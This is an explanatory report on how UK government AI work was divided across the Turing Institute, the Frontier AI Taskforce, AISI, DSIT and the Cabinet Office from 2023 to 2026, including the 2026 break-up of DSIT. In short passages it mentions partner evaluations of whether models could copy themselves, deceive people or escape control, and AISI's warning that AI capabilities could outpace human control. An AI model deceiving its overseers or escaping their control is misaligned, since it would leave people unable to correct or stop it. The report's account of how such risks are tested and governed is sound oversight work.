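Jean Innes, the Turing's incoming chief executive, was more enthusiastic about the Taskforce than Lawrence. She told the Lords that most of the leading work on AI now took place in industrial laboratories, and that the public sector could not match their budgets for staff and computing by carrying on as before. She said the government needed "a step change". Innes had worked in a government department and knew how hard it was to find people there who understood the technology.

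Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, then asked her about growing criticism of the Turing's direction. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had made the sharpest criticism in June, arguing that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. They said lack of money could not fully explain this, because Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and the open-source group EleutherAI had made progress on fairly low budgets. They wanted the government to close the Turing's AI work and spend the money on Sentinel, a new national laboratory that would test advanced AI and learn how to control it. The Turing would keep its research on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects or systems. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory* opened with the proposed laboratory and the country's heavy reliance on Google DeepMind.

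Innes rejected the criticism. The Turing was the first public partner of MI5, the domestic security service, and it had worked with the University of Exeter and the national air traffic control company to make air traffic control more resilient and less polluting. It had also helped the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, to write widely downloaded guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. These projects were useful, but none was about frontier language models, where the critics thought the Turing had fallen behind. Innes also mentioned the Turing's February 2023 strategy. Macon-Cooney and colleagues probably meant this document when they complained that the Turing's latest strategy barely mentioned such models.

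The government let the Turing's AI work continue and agreed new core funding for the institute in 2024. But it gave the testing of the most advanced models, which the critics had imagined Sentinel doing, largely to the Taskforce and then to AISI.

The Taskforce also sought technical help elsewhere. In September it announced four partners. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help, and Trail of Bits was a cybersecurity company. The Collective Intelligence Project would help test for social effects, and the Center for AI Safety would connect the Taskforce with other scientists. By the end of October the list also included Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, the research organisation RAND and Redwood Research, as well as two new partners. Apollo Research looked for signs that models might deceive people or escape their control, and OpenMined built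 software to help governments and research organisations work together on AI safety. The list, which OpenMined also published, had 11 partners and did not include the Turing.

The Turing welcomed the Taskforce from the beginning, and its chair, Doug Gurr, congratulated the government in the launch announcement in April. In November Dawn Butler, an MP on the Commons committee, asked how strong the relationship was. Mian named the Turing among the academic and civil society bodies whose work the government should build on, but he did not describe any joint project. He spoke separately of a small set of organisations that had supplied technical expertise before the summit. The Turing was thus a body to consult, while the 11 partners helped with the research itself. The Taskforce had only a few months before the summit, and most of its partners already specialised in the risks it wanted to demonstrate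 there.

The government gave the Turing more prominence after the summit. It said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that AISI would "look to work closely with" the Turing, but did not say on what.

Later ministers wanted a narrower role for the Turing. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the Science and Technology Secretary, wrote to the institute telling it to concentrate on defence and security, as Nevett and Kleinman (2025) reported in *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The Turing agreed to do more defence work but planned to keep its main projects on health and the environment, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*. In 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised its science but found its value for money and its fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory".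 The reviewers recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and UKRI promised to help the Turing draw up a plan by September.

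## Regulation, risk monitoring and public services: how the work was divided and later moved

Civil servants outside the Taskforce also worked on AI. Some in DSIT wrote the government's policy on regulating AI or tracked its risks, while teams in the Cabinet Office helped public bodies use it.

### Rules, risks and evidence inside DSIT

The Office for AI was responsible for the white paper on AI regulation that the government published in March 2023. The white paper's five proposed principles dealt with safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. The government planned for existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, to apply the principles in their own fields. DSIT would look for risks that no regulator covered.

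Some regulators had already started work on AI by September, as Michelle Donelan told the UK Parliament. The Competition and Markets Authority had published a first review of foundation models, and the medicines regulator had a roadmap for AI in medical devices. The Office for Nuclear Regulation was piloting a sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new technology. These regulators dealt with AI within a particular market or industry, and none had the general job of examining new models before release.

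At first the same officials worked on both regulation and the Taskforce. Sam Cannicott, a deputy director in DSIT, led the Office for AI, and his team was helping to set up the Taskforce soon after it published the white paper, according to *Sam Cannicott*, a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy. The Taskforce later had its own director and civil servants. Its role was to supply technical evidence, while regulation policy stayed with the Office for AI.

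More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the white paper on AI regulation. Donelan delayed the government's reply so that it could take account of the Bletchley summit, and DSIT published the reply on 6 February 2024. In the same month the Office for AI lost its separate name and became part of the AI Policy Directorate.

In September 2023 Donelan also announced that DSIT had set up the Central AI Risk Function to identify, measure and monitor AI risks, using expertise from government, industry and universities, including the Taskforce. The team owned the AI Risk Register, the government's record of these risks. Saqib Bhatti, answering for DSIT in February 2024, said that ten officials worked in the team, out of roughly 200 in the AI Policy Directorate and AISI together. At least 15 other departments had teams that dealt with AI risks in their own fields, but DSIT did not know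 how many people worked in them. With ten officials, the Central AI Risk Function needed researchers to supply much of the evidence for the register and other departments to act on it.

### An illustration: a model that could help with cyberattacks

Suppose that in November 2023 a test suggests an unreleased model could help an inexperienced attacker break into computer networks. The duties described below follow the remits the government had published.

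The Taskforce, or the AI Safety Institute (AISI) from 2 November 2023, would test a company's model if the company gave it access. Matt Clifford told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that testing should not be left to the companies, because private firms did not know enough about the most extreme cyber threats and competition pushed them to release models early. AISI could consult defence and security specialists. It would describe what a model could do, but would not certify any model as safe.

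The Central AI Risk Function would record the finding with its other information on AI and cyberattacks, and update the register if the risk had changed. Another department might be responsible for reducing the risk.

AISI would explain the result to ministers, the company and, where appropriate, regulators. The Office for AI would advise ministers on whether the result exposed a gap in regulation.

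The company would decide whether to delay the model, add safeguards or release it anyway. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was still working out how companies should respond when AISI found a risk. A regulator could step in if the company had broken a law the regulator enforced, such as data protection law, but releasing a model that was useful to hackers would not necessarily break such a law. Ministers could put pressure on the company or propose new legislation.

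The government was therefore better equipped to discover a dangerous ability in a model than to stop a company from releasing it. The remits were fairly clear on this point, and the weakness came from the government's decision to rely on voluntary agreements and existing law.

A later government also preferred existing regulators. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory powers, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for DSIT that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

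### Public services and the settlement of November 2023

The clearest overlap was in the government's own use of AI. In September 2023 the Taskforce's mission still included delivering public-sector uses of frontier models, but the Cabinet Office was already working on AI in public services. During 2023 its Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which oversaw departments' spending on digital technology, began drafting a strategy for AI in the public sector with DSIT and the Treasury.

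In November the Cabinet Office also gained the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a technical team set up to provide departments with expertise and shared AI infrastructure. i.AI estimated it would need £101 million over five years, nearly the same amount as the Taskforce's start-up funding, which covered two years. The CDDO began to set up its own AI team late in the year.

On 2 November DSIT divided the Taskforce's mission. AISI took over the safety research and evaluations, with the Taskforce's researchers as its first staff. The other two parts, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capability, stayed in DSIT as policy functions. Markson (2023) reported the division in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, for the magazine Civil Service World.

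The Taskforce's continuing budget went to AISI, and DSIT's policy paper included no figure for the other two functions. AISI would also have priority access to the AI Research Resource, the government's new computing facilities for researchers. In April the government had wanted the Taskforce to help steer its spending on computing, but AISI's role was now mainly to use the computers.

The division meant that Ian Hogarth, who stayed as chair, no longer had to fit public-service projects around safety research. It also kept testing separate from regulation and from decisions to release models. Donelan told Baroness Stowell that AISI would work with existing bodies to avoid duplicating their work. AISI planned to build on the CDEI's research on bias, where their work overlapped.

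The division of work did not settle who led on AI in public services. DSIT had moved this work between its own teams, which did not change the Cabinet Office's role. A department that wanted help with a chatbot at the end of 2023 could reasonably have asked DSIT, the CDDO or i.AI.

### What the auditors found

Four months later, the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that responsibility for AI was still split between DSIT and the Cabinet Office, and that their draft strategy for the public sector made neither accountable for delivering it. The auditors warned that this put value for money at risk.

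The two departments also used separate committees. The Office for AI had run a delivery group for the National AI Strategy until March 2022. In October 2023 DSIT set up the AI Directors' Policy Board, which included the CDDO, to oversee the strategy. But the CDDO planned to use its existing digital and data committees for AI in the public sector, and these had no members from schools, the police or the wider health sector. By March 2024 every department had a lead minister for AI, and the government was reviewing these arrangements.

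Both departments also issued guidance. The CDDO published advice on generative AI in January 2024, and in February DSIT announced that it would make the algorithmic transparency standard compulsory for government departments. Some public bodies told the auditors they did not know where to find a definitive view.

The National Audit Office also surveyed departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. It asked about AI that they had deployed, were piloting or were planning, and 87 bodies responded. The results describe the position in autumn 2023:

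| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Had deployed AI | 37% (32 bodies), with 74 uses in total |
| Were piloting or planning uses of AI | 70%, with a median of four uses each |
| Had an AI strategy | 21%; another 61% planned one |
| Had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI | 30%; another 46% planned them |
| Found it hard to recruit or keep staff with AI skills | 70% |

Of the 32 bodies that had deployed AI, 24 always or usually named a person responsible for each use. Only 15 always or usually identified uses at organisation level before deployment, so senior managers in the others may not have known about every system.

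The survey probably understated how much civil servants used AI, because it left out simple rules-based automation, AI built into standard tools such as spam filters, and employees' own use of public chatbots. Those chatbots ran on the type of model that the Taskforce was supposed to bring into public services. But the survey did measure official adoption, and most organisations had adopted little or nothing, so the unclear ownership mattered mainly for future projects.

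The government expected a lot from those projects. The CDDO had estimated that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine and could be automated, but it had not examined whether this was feasible or what it would cost.

### Together in DSIT, then apart again

The Labour government elected in July 2024 moved the CDDO, i.AI and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built shared online services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as described in BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. The government wanted DSIT to become the "digital centre of government" and work closely with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government relaunches DSIT as digital centre of government* (2024). In January 2025 DSIT merged the three teams into a larger GDS.

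One secretary of state was now responsible for AI policy, model testing and the main teams that helped public bodies use AI, which largely resolved the problem the auditors had found. In June 2025 DSIT also took over responsibility for cyber security from the Cabinet Office (DSIT, 2026). In August Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's first director, became DSIT's interim director general for AI. His responsibilities included both AISI and "AI opportunities", according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

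The arrangement lasted two years. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and one of his first decisions was to break up DSIT. AI strategy, public-sector adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July. GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Cyber security went there too, according to an internal document described in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, along with the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million programme to build up British AI.

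The three parts of the Taskforce's 2023 mission were now spread across three departments. AISI's safety work was at the centre of government, and the Sovereign AI Unit's work on UK capability was in the business department. The Cabinet Office led on AI in the civil service, but i.AI went to DCMS because it had become part of GDS. In the cyberattack example, AISI would still test the model, but a different department would be responsible for cyber security.

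### The taskforces of 2023 and 2026

Burnham also created a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and science minister until the change of government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* set out the taskforce's role on 24 July.

| | Taskforce of 2023 | AI Taskforce of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mainly safety research and testing; public-sector uses and UK capability were also in its mission | To direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, including adoption across the public sector |
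| Location | DSIT | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, who reported to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State | Lord Vallance, who reports to the Prime Minister |
| Officials | Answered to DSIT's permanent secretary | Answer to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, and the AI minister |
| Model testing | By its own researchers | By AISI, a separate body |

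Both governments cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. The taskforce Rishi Sunak announced in April 2023 emphasised growth and public services, and the new team's purpose is closer to that than to the purpose of the safety team Hogarth later built.

Some of the same people have worked on both. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott will lead the new taskforce's officials. In September, Jade Leung, who joined the 2023 Taskforce from OpenAI, became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her joint post links the new team directly to the institute's research.

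### The argument over the move

The government argued that AI affected every department and therefore needed central direction. It said a team with a clear line to the Prime Minister could achieve more, and it gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend Cabinet.

The government also said that AI would be at the very centre of government for the first time. This was partly true, because overall AI strategy had been DSIT's job and Viscount Camrose, the AI minister in 2023, had been a junior minister. But Hogarth had already reported to a prime minister, and the CDDO and i.AI had started in the Cabinet Office.

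Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, called the break-up a mistake. She argued that DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital strategy, whereas the new AI minister's responsibilities were split between two departments, neither of which had GDS. She also doubted that the Cabinet Office would speed up adoption, because GDS had struggled to change public services when it was there. She said that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and that DSIT had only just recovered from the previous one.

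Her point about GDS is the strongest, because it matches what the National Audit Office found in 2024. One department again leads on adoption while many of the specialists who build the tools work in another. The new taskforce could overcome this split if the Prime Minister backs it in disputes, but DCMS ministers will still have their own priorities for GDS.

The Institute for Government supported a stronger centre of government. Its commission had recommended an office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in 2024, and Thomas, in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, welcomed the new one and worried only that the changes might not go far enough. One can support that office, as the think tank did, and still think DSIT should have survived.

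### How far the transfer has gone

The Lords questioned ministers about the break-up soon after Burnham announced it. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said that any such reorganisation would take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that he wanted assurance that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit would keep their momentum. Ruth Anderson replied for the government by pointing to Narayan's place in Cabinet, which did not explain how AISI would avoid disruption.

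The details were still unconfirmed in August. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked three secretaries of state whether a leaked list of team moves was correct and when each move would be complete. She wanted replies by 21 August (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). Onwurah saw merit in spreading technology policy across government, but feared that important issues would lose priority.

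By the end of November AISI was advising the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, directly. Its directors are Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. They wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of their letter to a committee of MPs the next day. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks.

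The administrative move is harder to confirm. At the start of December, AISI's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of DSIT. The description may have been out of date, since the Cabinet Office had announced Leung's appointment to the institute more than two months earlier.
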